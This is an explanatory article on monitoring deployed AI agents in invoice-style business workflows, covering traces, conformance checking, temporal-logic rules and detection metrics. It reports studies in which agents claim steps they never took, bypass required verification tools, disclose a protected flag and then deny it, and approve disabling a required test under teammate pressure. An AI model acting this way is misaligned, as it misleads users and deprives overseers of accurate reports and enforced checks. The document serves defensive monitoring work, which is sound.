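# Monitoring deployed AI systems for unusual routing, skipped checks and mismatched outputs in business workflows

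## What counts as unusual behaviour in an AI-run workflow

Many companies use AI models to handle routine paperwork. A model reads an incoming document, runs checks on it and chooses where to send it next, often with nobody watching. Monitoring such a system means measuring what it does once it is in use. Developers test models before release, but under controlled conditions, and the same model can act differently on the same input. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, give both facts as reasons to keep measuring after launch. Their work for NIST, the US standards agency, drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and found that good practice, tested methods and even a shared vocabulary were at an early stage.

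A workflow is the ordered set of steps by which a business handles a case, such as an invoice, from arrival to final action. A run is one pass of one case through the workflow. A trace is the time-ordered record of the system's calls to the model and to tools during that run, with the inputs and results of each call. A tool here is any ordinary program that the model can call, such as a supplier register or a payment system. Software engineers were collecting traces long before businesses used AI models. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (Anderson and Reza, 2026) describes a trace as a collection of spans, each of which records one action by one component, and cites Google's use of tracing on its search infrastructure as one of the first at large scale.

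### An invoice workflow

A hypothetical firm receives 2,000 documents a day: 1,600 invoices, 300 credit notes and 100 contracts. A model identifies each document's type, extracts fields such as supplier, amount and bank account, checks the supplier against the firm's register, looks for a matching purchase order and chooses a route for the case. On a normal day, 60% of the invoices (960) go straight to automatic payment, 35% (560) go to a clerk and 5% (80) go to a manager.

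These shares are part of the firm's baseline, the record of past behaviour that the firm compares with new behaviour. The baseline also covers which steps usually come before a payment and what the output usually looks like for each type of document.

Now suppose that three odd runs turn up on the same Tuesday. The first takes a changed route, sending a €640 invoice from a supplier the firm has paid every month for years to a manager, although similar invoices nearly always go straight to payment. The second skips a required check. It sends a €7,300 invoice to automatic payment, and its trace contains no call to the supplier register, which the firm's procedure requires before any payment. In the third, a supplier sends a credit note for €1,200, which lowers what the firm owes. The model correctly identifies it as a credit note but issues an instruction to pay the supplier €1,200. The amount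 and account number are valid, but a payment instruction makes no sense for a credit note.

### Failures without an error message

Engineers who monitor ordinary software look mainly at errors, speed and uptime. None of Tuesday's runs would catch their attention, because the model returned well-formed answers in the usual time, the payment system accepted the instructions, and the servers stayed up. Rao and colleagues classify this as operational monitoring, which covers whether the service keeps running consistently. They distinguish it from functionality monitoring, which covers whether the system still works as intended. Even excellent operational monitoring can therefore miss payments made on credit notes.

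OpenTelemetry is the common industry standard for collecting traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend the standard to agents, programs that use a model to decide which tools to call. Software must fill in the format's error type field if an operation ends in an error. But an agent can pay the wrong party in an operation that ends normally, and this field would not record that mistake.

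Conventional software built from small services usually gives an error code when it fails, but agents can fail silently, according to Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. The silent failures they list include a wrong choice of tool or path, needless loops, an answer that leaves out something the user asked for, a tool that fails quietly, and information that does not reach the next agent. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, define the same problem as an agent leaving a task undone without an exception, an error code or a jump in response time.

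Reading the model's own account of its work doesn't help either. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs from a customer-service benchmark in which models change bookings, process returns and fix phone problems for simulated customers. The benchmark scores each run by the final state of the database, regardless of what the model wrote. In some failed runs, the model sent the customer a message saying that a refund had gone through, but the database had no record of it. Advani calls this false success, and it made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. The figure was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The tasks also differ in other ways, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap.

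### What to record

The record of a tool call should therefore come from the tool or the software that ran it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, describes one failure in which the model makes up a plausible result without calling the tool, and another in which the tool returns an empty or cut-off result and the agent treats it as a success. In the invoice firm, either failure could lead the model to write "supplier verified". The register's own log would show no lookup in the first case and an empty answer in the second.

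There are several designs for making such records hard to fake. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the model can only request a call. The surrounding software carries it out and signs a receipt listing the tool's name, the time, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so a call it invented has no valid receipt. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) distinguishes a call that never ran because the request was malformed from a call that ran and failed. The supplier goes unchecked in both cases, but a malformed request points to a problem with the model, while a failed call points to a problem with the register.

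Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, goes further and argues that the outside service receiving the call should sign the receipt, since whoever operates the agent could otherwise rewrite the log. A firm monitoring its own invoices probably doesn't need this, because it is worried about model mistakes and has little reason to deceive itself. Figuera also concedes that a call the agent never makes produces no receipt. The firm can therefore find a skipped check only by comparing the receipts with a list of the calls the agent should have made.

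Besides tool calls, the firm should record the document type and the amount, so that its baseline compares like with like. A manager might see 1% of invoices below €1,000 and 50% of those above €20,000, and the overall rate of 5% would hide both figures. The firm also needs to record the versions of the model and the prompt (the written instructions the model works under), so that it can connect a change in behaviour with a change in the system. It should record both the route the model chose and the final action logged by the payment system, since the two can differ.

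The OpenTelemetry format has fields for the model's name and the agent's version, but it records the model's instructions and incoming messages only if the user turns this on. A firm that keeps the default settings may therefore log every model call without its inputs. The firm also has to add its own fields for document type, amount and route, which are specific to its business. The format still has "Development" status, so field names may change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a planned international standard at the final-draft stage, sets out common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems.

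What a firm can learn from its logs also depends on where it records them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging happens inside the agent software, while a smaller group of systems record at the boundary, where a call leaves the agent and reaches a tool. Boundary logs catch activity that the agent software does not report, but they carry less context. For example, the supplier register can record that a lookup of supplier 4471 took place at 09:14:06, but it can't record which invoice the lookup was for unless every call carries the case number. Without that number, the firm can't connect the register's log to the agent's log to trace the case. Rao and colleagues report that joining logs across separate systems is one of the difficulties.

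Wang and colleagues also found that studies record inputs, results and timings far more consistently than permissions, meaning what the agent was authorised to do. This gap is a problem for payments, because whether an instruction is a breach can depend on the agent's spending limit.

### From raw messages to named activities

A raw trace is too detailed to compare with anything. Every invoice has its own number, supplier and amount, and a model seldom words its answers the same way twice, so on paper all 1,600 invoice runs are unique. Before it can count anything the firm has to reduce each trace to a short list of named activities. For an ordinary €640 invoice the result could look like this:

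| Time | Raw record | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Model call; answer "invoice" | Identify type |
| 09:14:05 | Model call; answer lists supplier 4471, €640.00, account number | Extract fields |
| 09:14:06 | Supplier register; lookup 4471; "active, account matches" | Check supplier |
| 09:14:07 | Purchase-order database; order 88120; total €640.00 | Match purchase order |
| 09:14:09 | Model call; answer "pay automatically" | Choose route: automatic |
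| 09:14:10 | Payment system; €640.00 accepted | Pay |

In the trace of the €7,300 invoice the third row would be missing, and the rest would look much the same.

Tool calls can be labelled with the tool's name, but model calls are harder to label. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) groups model calls by their standing instructions, so every call made with the "extract the fields" prompt counts as one activity, whatever the model replied. Turns in free conversation can't be grouped this way, so *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model read all the collected sessions, write a shared list of labels and assign one to each turn. "Passing this to accounts" and "a clerk should look at this one" then both become "route to clerk".

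The choice of labels determines what a monitor can find. Including the amount in the label makes every run look unusual, while labels that are too broad hide real differences. Wang and colleagues warn that records can share a format without sharing a meaning. One tool might check that a supplier exists, and another that the bank account belongs to that supplier. If the firm labels both "check supplier", a run that skipped the second check will look complete.

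Once runs are lists of activities, the firm can borrow from process mining, which reconstructs how a business process really works from its time-stamped events. *Agentic AI Process Observability*, an October 2025 paper by Fournier, Limonad and David of IBM, applies this to a toy system with three agents: one to break a sum into parts, a calculator with arithmetic tools, and a manager instructed to delegate and not to call tools itself. The researchers gave the system the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, in 290 runs. They recorded each tool call and its time in a table, treated the run number as the trace, and named each activity by joining the agent's name to the tool's name.

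They drew two maps from this table. One showed which activities tended to follow which and how often, and the other showed which calls seemed to depend on which. The first map showed that, in rare cases, the calculator used its tool for evaluating parentheses although the sum has none, because the model had put brackets around parts of it unprompted. The second showed that the manager did arithmetic itself in most runs, against its instructions. The researchers could detect this only because they labelled activities by agent as well as by tool. Otherwise, an addition by the manager would have looked the same as one by the calculator. Giving the manager an empty list of tools did not fully stop the calls, but they stopped after the researchers used stricter wording in the task and in the manager's role description.

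Fournier and colleagues studied a toy calculator, which is very different from an accounts department, and they ask for tests on real applications. Their arithmetic on how many runs a baseline needs still applies. If a branch occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a branch that occurs 1% of the time, it takes at least 299 runs to bring that chance below 5%, so their 290 runs were slightly too few. The invoice firm processes that many invoices in a fraction of a day, but it handles only 100 contracts a day, so it needs three days to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% branch among contracts.

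Measuring a share accurately takes more runs than seeing a branch once. The usual formula is *n* = *Z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*E*², where *E* is the margin of error and *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To know the managers' 5% share to within one percentage point, the firm needs about 1,825 invoices, a little over a day's worth. Both calculations assume that runs are independent, but fifty invoices from one supplier on the same odd template are closer to one observation than to fifty.

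### Unusual and wrong

An output or action is out of character when it is unlikely given how the same system has handled similar cases, whether it is right or wrong. The calculator study found a rare behaviour that was harmless and a common one that broke the rules. This mismatch between what is unusual and what is wrong is the main difficulty with any monitor that works from past behaviour.

| | Right | Wrong |
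|---|---|---|
| Usual | A €640 invoice matches its purchase order and goes straight to payment. | Since launch, the model has let a quarter of automatic payments through without checking the supplier. |
| Unusual | A €640 invoice goes to a manager because the supplier changed its bank account last week. | The model issues a €1,200 payment on a credit note. |

A baseline sorts runs into the rows of this table, but the firm needs to know which column each run belongs in. To find out, somebody has to open the case or test it against a rule or a source document. Tuesday's invoice went to a manager, but that route alone doesn't show which column it belongs in.

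The top right cell is the worst of the four, because a monitor that learns from past behaviour will never flag it. Suppose that from the first day the model skips the supplier check on 240 of the 960 invoices it pays automatically. The firm builds its baseline from the first month, so the baseline includes a missing check in 25% of automatic payments. The daily share stays at about 25% after that, and the monitor raises no alarm. If an engineer later notices the problem and repairs the prompt, the share drops to zero overnight, and that drop triggers the monitor's first alarm.

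Choosing the baseline more carefully is a partial remedy. Naagarajan and Streif build theirs only from trusted runs, meaning runs that later events have shown to be successful. The invoice firm could use payments that have since passed an audit. That would keep wrong payments out of the baseline but let in runs that skipped the check and happened to pay an honest supplier. According to work that Advani cites, agents often reach the right result by breaking procedure. To detect skipped checks, the firm needs a written statement of what should happen, which past runs cannot supply.

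### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

Two rates describe how well a monitor works: the detection rate, which is the share of faulty runs it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound runs it flags. Suppose 20 of the firm's 2,000 runs one day are faulty and the other 1,980 are sound. A monitor that flags 16 of the faulty runs and 99 of the sound ones has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

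Most monitors give odder runs higher scores and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can catch more faulty runs, but it can also flag more sound ones. Suppose three faulty runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four sound runs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 catches one of the three faulty runs with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three but also flags one of the four sound runs.

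AUROC compares monitors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random faulty run above a random sound one. The three faulty and four sound runs above make 12 pairs of one faulty and one sound run. The faulty run with a score of 0.9 scores higher than all four sound runs, and the other two faulty runs each score higher than three. The monitor therefore ranks 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

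Advani asked five AI models to read each run and judge whether the agent had finished the task. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from true ones, across five ways of prompting them. A simple classifier that weighs words and word pairs, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not met in training. On a related benchmark, Naagarajan and Streif measured 0.433 for a judge model, roughly equal to guessing given their margin of error, and 0.716 for counting the steps in a run.

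AUROC doesn't depend on how rare faults are, and in a working office they are rare. On the day with 20 faulty runs, the monitor that catches 80% of faulty runs and flags 5% of good ones produces 115 flags, of which 16, or 14%, are real. On a day with only five faulty runs, its AUROC is the same, but only four of its roughly 104 flags are real. Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold to allow flags on up to 10% of good runs, which in this firm would mean nearly 200 good documents a day. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review.

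## Checking that required steps were carried out

A program can find a skipped check by comparing each trace with the firm's written procedure. This is called conformance checking, a branch of process mining. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main ways of doing it: separate rules, replay and alignment.

### Comparing a trace with the procedure

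Suppose the invoice firm's procedure has the same six steps as the trace of the €640 invoice, except that a run can end with a transfer to a clerk or manager instead of a payment. The model may check the supplier before or after matching the purchase order, but it must do both before choosing a route.

The simplest technique turns this procedure into separate rules and tests each one against the trace. One rule could limit how often an activity occurs, such as one payment per invoice. A second could require one activity to follow another, such as a choice of route after every extraction. A third could forbid two activities from occurring in the same run, such as an automatic payment and a transfer to a clerk. The program reports the broken rules by name.

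Replay uses a diagram of the procedure. The program moves markers, called tokens, through the diagram as it reads the trace. When it reads "Extract fields", it places one token in front of "Check supplier" and another in front of "Match purchase order". Each of those steps uses up its token and produces a new one, and "Choose route" needs both new tokens. In the trace of Tuesday's €7,300 invoice, "Choose route" comes straight after "Match purchase order", so one token is missing. The program adds the missing token, records the gap and continues. At the end of the run, a token remains in front of "Check supplier", the step the model skipped.

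Alignment finds the permitted sequence closest to the trace and lists the differences. For the €7,300 invoice, five steps match, and the supplier check is in the procedure but not in the trace. If the model had checked the supplier after paying, the alignment would show a missing check before the payment and an extra check after it. Rehse and colleagues call alignment the state of the art.

Replay and alignment also give each trace a fitness score, where 1 means the trace follows the procedure exactly. In the replay of the €7,300 invoice, the program produces seven tokens and uses seven, with one missing and one left over, so the fitness is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. An alignment score compares the total weight of the differences with the worst case, in which nothing matches. If each mismatch counts as 1, the worst case here is 11 (five steps in the trace and six in the procedure), and the fitness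 is 1 − 1/11, or 0.91.

Both scores look good even though the run skipped the supplier check, which protects the firm from fraud. That check counts the same as any other step unless someone gives it a higher weight. An alarm for a missing supplier check is therefore more useful than an alarm on overall fitness.

Few organisations use conformance checking so far, according to Rehse and colleagues. The reasons they give include heavy computation and the lack of a written process model. A firm that runs a workflow with an AI model has usually already described the procedure in the prompt, which partly solves the second problem, but it still has to turn that description into exact rules.

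### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about programs. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G ("at every point from now on"), F ("at some point from now on") and U ("until").

In words, the firm's rule is that no payment may occur before a supplier check. In temporal logic it is:

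¬pay W check

The sign ¬ means "not", and W is a weaker form of "until". The formula holds if no payment happens before the check, or if neither ever happens. The ordinary "until" requires a check to happen eventually, so it would flag an unreadable invoice that the model rightly passed to a clerk without looking up the supplier.

A program can test this rule one step at a time:

| Step | €640 invoice | State of the rule | €7,300 invoice | State of the rule |
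|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify type | Open | Identify type | Open |
| 2 | Extract fields | Open | Extract fields | Open |
| 3 | Check supplier | Satisfied | Match purchase order | Open |
| 4 | Match purchase order | Satisfied | Choose route | Open |
| 5 | Choose route | Satisfied | Pay | Broken |
| 6 | Pay | Satisfied | | |

"Open" means that later steps could still satisfy or break the rule. In the €640 run, the check at step 3 satisfies the rule for the rest of the run. This is a weakness if one run can pay two suppliers, because a check on the first supplier would also clear the payment to the second.

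Applying the rule to each supplier separately fixes this: for every supplier *s* that the run pays, ¬pay(*s*) W check(*s*). This also catches a model that looks up supplier 4417 and pays supplier 4471. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) present a rule language for AI agents that supports such statements. Their software collects the relevant values from the trace and tests the rule once for each value.

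Small details of a rule language can produce many false alarms. AgentLTL has a built-in test called Before, which checks whether the first call to one tool came before the first call to another. It returns "false" if either call never happened. A firm that wrote its rule as "check before pay" would therefore flag all 640 invoices a day that end with a transfer to a clerk or manager instead of a payment. To avoid this, it would have to add "or there was no payment" to the rule.

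### Which rules can block an action

The firm can test a rule on the finished trace or before each tool call. In the second case, software between the agent and its tools adds the proposed call to the trace so far. If the resulting trace would break a rule no matter what came next, the software refuses the call. For the €7,300 invoice, it would stop the payment at step 5, before the payment system received anything.

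Some rules can't be checked until the run ends, so Elkoussy and Perez leave them until then. Suppose that every payment must have a later entry in the firm's ledger, written G(pay → F ledger). If there is no entry just after a payment, the rule isn't yet broken, because the next step could add one. A deadline makes it possible to detect a violation before the run ends. If the entry must come within three steps, the rule is broken as soon as three steps pass without one.

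The firm also has to define when a run ends. An invoice that has been waiting two days for a clerk is unfinished, and checking it too early would mark late steps as missing.

The wording of a requirement can determine whether a monitor detects a skipped step in time to prevent harm. If the rule is "Every invoice gets a supplier check", the monitor can't confirm a violation until the run ends, when the money may be gone. Rewording the rule as "No payment before a supplier check" lets the monitor block the payment. It therefore makes sense to tie each required check to the irreversible action it must precede.

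### AgentLTL's rules and score

AgentLTL sorts its rules into six layers and gives each layer a weight. Here they are with a rule for the invoice firm in each layer, applied to the €7,300 invoice:

| Layer | Weight | Example rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | 2.0 | The case goes to automatic payment and not to a clerk | Met |
| 2. Values given in the prompt | 1.5 | The payment carries the case number from the prompt | Met |
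| 3. Whole sequence | 4.0 | All steps occur in the required order | Broken |
| 4. Order of pairs | 3.0 | The supplier check comes before the payment | Broken |
| 5. Number of calls | 3.0 | The supplier register receives exactly one call | Broken |
| 6. Exact values | 1.0 | The amount paid equals the amount extracted | Met |

The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the run satisfies:

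*C* = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

In the example, the broken rules have a total weight of 10 and all the rules together have a weight of 14.5, so *C* = 1 − 10/14.5, or 0.31. One skipped check breaks rules in three layers and lowers the run's score by more than two-thirds. The replay gave the same run 0.86. Each score depends on how its designer chose to count a missing step, so neither is the true one. Elkoussy and Perez say that their weights are a design choice and strongly affect the score. They gave exact values a low weight because one early arithmetic mistake can make every later value wrong.

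The test used twelve kinds of procedure, with loops, branches and lists of items to process. The tools did simple arithmetic under neutral names such as "tool_a", so a model had to follow the written procedure and couldn't guess it from the names. The tasks needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. Seven models each made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, nothing interfered with the model. In the second, "block-and-warn", the software refused a call that broke a rule and told the model why, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it exactly. In the third, "soft-block", the software also refused such calls, and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

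| Model | Compliance: no blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: no blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
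| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

Blocking calls with a warning raised compliance for five of the seven models. Most of their mistakes were in the order of steps, which a model can correct after a warning. After a warning about the overall sequence, the models repeated the blocked call only about 1% of the time. The warnings also kept some models from stopping too early.

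Block-and-warn raised the average share of correct answers by about two percentage points, but only two models improved, both by a large amount, and the other five got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share fell from 94% to 71%. Elkoussy and Perez have no settled explanation of when blocking helps and when it hurts.

Forced stopping lowered the share of correct answers for all seven models, by 13 points on average. A model that has broken a rule three times may still be able to recover if the run continues. Stopping can do more damage in a real workflow than in this test, where no action had lasting effects. For example, if the software halts a run after the payment but before the ledger entry, the payment goes unrecorded.

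Block-and-warn has a flaw for payments, since a model could send money without a supplier check by repeating the request. The firm would want to block every payment that lacks this check and pass the case to a clerk so it doesn't get stuck. It could just record violations of less important rules.

The runs without blocking also show that a model can give the right answer without following the correct procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the whole sequence. Some of those failures might be harmless in an office. Elkoussy and Perez derived the rules for each task from a single reference run, so a model could break them by making several calls at once where the reference run made them one after another. The invoice firm lets the model match the purchase order before or after checking the supplier, so its rules have to allow for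 both.

### How often models skip required steps

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) provides the best measurements on business procedures. The study tested four models of different sizes on SOP-Bench, a benchmark of written procedures from areas such as healthcare, logistics and finance, with simulated tools. The 15,475 trials covered tasks from 13 of the benchmark's business areas. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server gave it one step at a time and released the next only after the model had reported a result for the current one.

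In the "know your business" area, which involves verifying business customers, 31–49% of the models' correct answers bypassed the prescribed verification tools when the prompt included the full procedure. Schabert and Peters describe these answers as reached without any of the tools, but their measure counts any run that called fewer than half of those expected. Across twelve areas, such answers made up 2.1–4.5% of all trials.

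Releasing one step at a time cut these answers to 0.2–0.3% of all trials.

| Model | Runs using at least half the expected tools | "Know your business": correct answers that bypassed the tools | Change in accuracy, all areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 22 of 50 → 3 of 39 | +2.3 points (within the margin of error) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 36 of 73 → 0 of 35 | −2.5 points |
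| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 20 of 65 → 0 of 50 | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 34 of 71 → 0 of 54 | −3.8 points |

The three larger models lost some accuracy, partly because they could no longer take shortcuts that happened to work. In "know your business", DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 73 to 35, but the number backed by the tools barely changed, from 37 to 35. Kimi's tool-backed correct answers rose from 37 to 54. The method did worst on procedures with many branches, where a model that sees only the current step can't look ahead. In one such area, video classification, the share of answers that were both correct and backed by the tools fell by 22 points on average. Running a procedure this way also cost two to three times as much, since the model reread the growing conversation at every step.

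The improvement in following the procedure depends on the threshold Schabert and Peters use. They counted a run as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the expected tools. If they require every expected tool, the gain reverses for two models, with GLM falling from 87% to 84% and Kimi from 89% to 83%. The stricter standard isn't clearly better, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires, and a case may legitimately end early or take a branch that needs fewer tools. They tried to infer such a list from successful runs, but each of the two ways of giving the model the procedure looked worse when the list came from runs that used the other.

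The benchmark's measure also ignores the order of the calls, the values the model passed and whether it used the results. The invoice firm has an advantage over the benchmark because it knows which checks an invoice, a credit note and a contract each require, and can write them down.

Operators still need to monitor tool use when a procedure is strictly worded. In a preliminary study with DeepSeek V3.2, Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures with explicit words such as "MUST", exact tool names and decision thresholds. Accuracy rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of correct answers that the model reached by bypassing the tools rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the clearer text let it work out more of the answers by itself.

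### Violations behind reported successes

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports a much larger figure. It examined three models from 2025 on tau-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. Between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral-Large-3) of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3's success rate dropped from 68% to 16% when only runs without violations counted. That put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, which it had beaten on the ordinary score.

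These numbers cover more than skipped checks. Cao and colleagues counted six kinds of violation: breaking the policy, misstating the policy, misreporting data, claiming actions that didn't happen (or leaving out ones that did), disregarding the customer's wishes and leaving a question unanswered. Skipping a check is one way of breaking the policy, which made up 24–35% of the violations in the airline runs they read by hand. An agent that carried out every step but told a customer the wrong baggage allowance would also be counted.

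The figures rest on the verdicts of a judge model, GPT-5, which was also one of the three models tested and performed best. A different judge would have helped to test for bias. The researchers read all 131 of the airline successes that the judge had marked as containing violations, and agreed with it in 94–95% of them. They also confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 of its findings. Both checks covered only violations the judge had reported, so they don't show how many it missed. The judge also had the benchmark's information about the correct outcome, which a firm reviewing live cases wouldn't have.

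Tau-bench has faults that make the count too high in some cases and too low in others. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight, which the policy doesn't allow. The agent correctly refuses and offers a new booking, and the customer accepts. But the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message that accepted the offer, so the agent never got a turn to make the booking. The benchmark recorded a success because the database hadn't changed, while the judge marked a violation because the booking hadn't been made. If the agent had made the booking, the benchmark would have recorded a failure, because it treated any change to the database as wrong.

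### Steps claimed and results ignored

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that claimed steps they hadn't taken, in tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. In one case, an agent booking a flight clicked "Pay" and didn't look at the page that followed. It then reported a message saying the payment had gone through, although the browser still showed the payment form. The agent entered two flights in the user's calendar as confirmed and told the user the booking was complete.

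In another case, an agent had to email a new employee and attach the staff handbook. It noted in its reasoning that it couldn't read the file and wouldn't be able to attach it, but it sent an email saying the handbook was attached and never told the employee about the problem.

Conformance checking catches steps that a model reported but did not carry out if it uses the tools' own records. For example, if an email tool's record contains no attachment, a rule requiring one fails. The step-by-step server in Schabert and Peters's study released the next step when the model reported that the current one was complete. A firm that adopts this method could make the server check for the tool's record first.

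The problem is harder when the model takes the step but disregards the result. In one of the tau-bench runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the customer's profile, which listed a regular membership, but then described the customer as a Gold member in its summary when it passed the case to a human colleague. The trace showed the lookup in the right place, so a rule that checked only whether it had happened would have passed the run. Baek and colleagues report a similar case in which an agent read a customer's internal risk flag and the rule against revealing it, disclosed the flag to the customer anyway, and then stated that it hadn't.

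The invoice firm can fix this by adding the required result to the rule. "No payment before a supplier check" becomes "no payment before a supplier check that returned 'active, account matches'". If the register shows that the account doesn't match and the model pays anyway, only the new rule is broken. This is easy to check when a tool returns one of a few fixed results. But the false Gold membership was in a sentence the model wrote, so to catch it a program has to compare the content of that sentence with the profile.

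### Checks in teams of agents

A firm may divide a workflow among several agents, so that one reads the invoice, another checks the supplier and a third pays. Each agent can then leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines this effect as diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why human bystanders leave an emergency to each other. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than a single agent did, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

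Teammates can also persuade an agent to skip a required step. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a software task in which a teammate asks the model to approve disabling a required test. Under the same safety rule, Claude Opus 5.5 approved the request in 22% of runs when one teammate asked and in 43–48% when four, eight or sixteen teammates backed it. In another task, a model had to review its teammates' logs for misconduct. With sixteen teammates, a model called Argon wrongly cleared them in 6% of runs, while two others, Astra and Sol, opened all sixteen logs every time.

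A rule enforced by software outside the team of agents doesn't weaken when more agents ask for an exception, but it has to cover the whole case. If one agent checks the supplier and another makes the payment, neither agent's trace will contain both steps. The firm therefore needs to join the traces by case number before it applies the rule.

### Legitimate exceptions and faulty procedures

Some runs should depart from the standard procedure. For example, a manager may approve a payment by hand when the supplier register is out of service. If this happens for 2% of the 960 automatic payments, the simple rule produces about 19 false alarms a day. The firm can write the exception into the rule: ¬pay W (check ∨ approval), where ∨ means "or". The manager should record the approval in a separate system, because otherwise the model could satisfy the rule by writing that a manager had agreed.

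Nobody can list every exception in advance. AgentLTL's rules are fixed before the run starts, but Elkoussy and Perez note that a procedure may need to change during the run, for example when an empty search result makes the next step pointless. Schabert and Peters had to exclude one business area, video annotation, from their figures on how well procedures were followed because it had too many valid branches. Rules are most dependable for the few checks that every path to a given action must include.

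Repeated failures at one step can also mean that the procedure is wrong. In a pilot run of the SOP-Bench customer-service tasks, accuracy was 14 points lower when the model received one step at a time. The traces showed two steps where the model was instructed to check whether to escalate a case before checking whether it had been resolved. Reordering these checks reduced the drop to 4 points.

In a warehouse task that Schabert and Peters excluded from their main results, a tool was supposed to report whether a package's barcode matched the order. Because of a programming error, its result depended on whether the order number was even. The result differed from the benchmark's correct answer in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 59%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45% when it received the steps one by one and used the tool. With the whole procedure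 in its prompt, it bypassed the tool, read the answer from the input data and scored 57%. A firm that finds many skipped checks at the same step should therefore test the check as well as the model, for instance by looking up a few suppliers whose status it already knows.

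## Checking that the output fits the document

A model can carry out every required check on an invoice and still pay the wrong amount because it misread a figure or mistook the document for another type. The trace will look normal, so the firm has to compare the output with the document to find such mistakes.

### How often models misread business documents

The best systems now read ordinary invoices almost perfectly. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems in June and July 2026 on 370 documents of 67 types. Each system received a document and a list of fields to fill in. The table shows F1 scores, which are high only if a system returns most of the expected values and most of the values it returns are right.

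| Documents | LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | Codex (GPT-5.5) | Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts and invoices | 97.4% | 98.2% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Files whose type the system must identify first | 96.5% | 97.5% | 76.7% | 97.2% |
| Real-estate closing statements | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 94.7% |
| Finance and fund holdings | 96.3% | 96.2% | 84.7% | 75.4% |
| Healthcare remittances | 92.6% | 82.8% | 95.1% | 74.5% |
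| Legal and bankruptcy filings | 96.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% | 58.3% |

LlamaExtract is a specialised extraction service sold by the researchers' employer. Codex and Claude Code are agents that can write and run programs to read a file, while Gemini answered in a single call.

A low score can come from missing values as well as wrong ones. Legal filings often contain very long lists, and many systems stopped partway through them. Claude Code returned nothing for 34 of the 370 documents, mostly because the document or the list of fields exceeded a limit.

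A system that gets each value right 98% of the time would still leave many faulty invoices. If an invoice has ten values, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so the invoice firm would have a wrong value in about 290 of its 1,600 invoices a day. The true number of faulty invoices would probably be lower, because errors tend to cluster in badly scanned or oddly laid-out documents.

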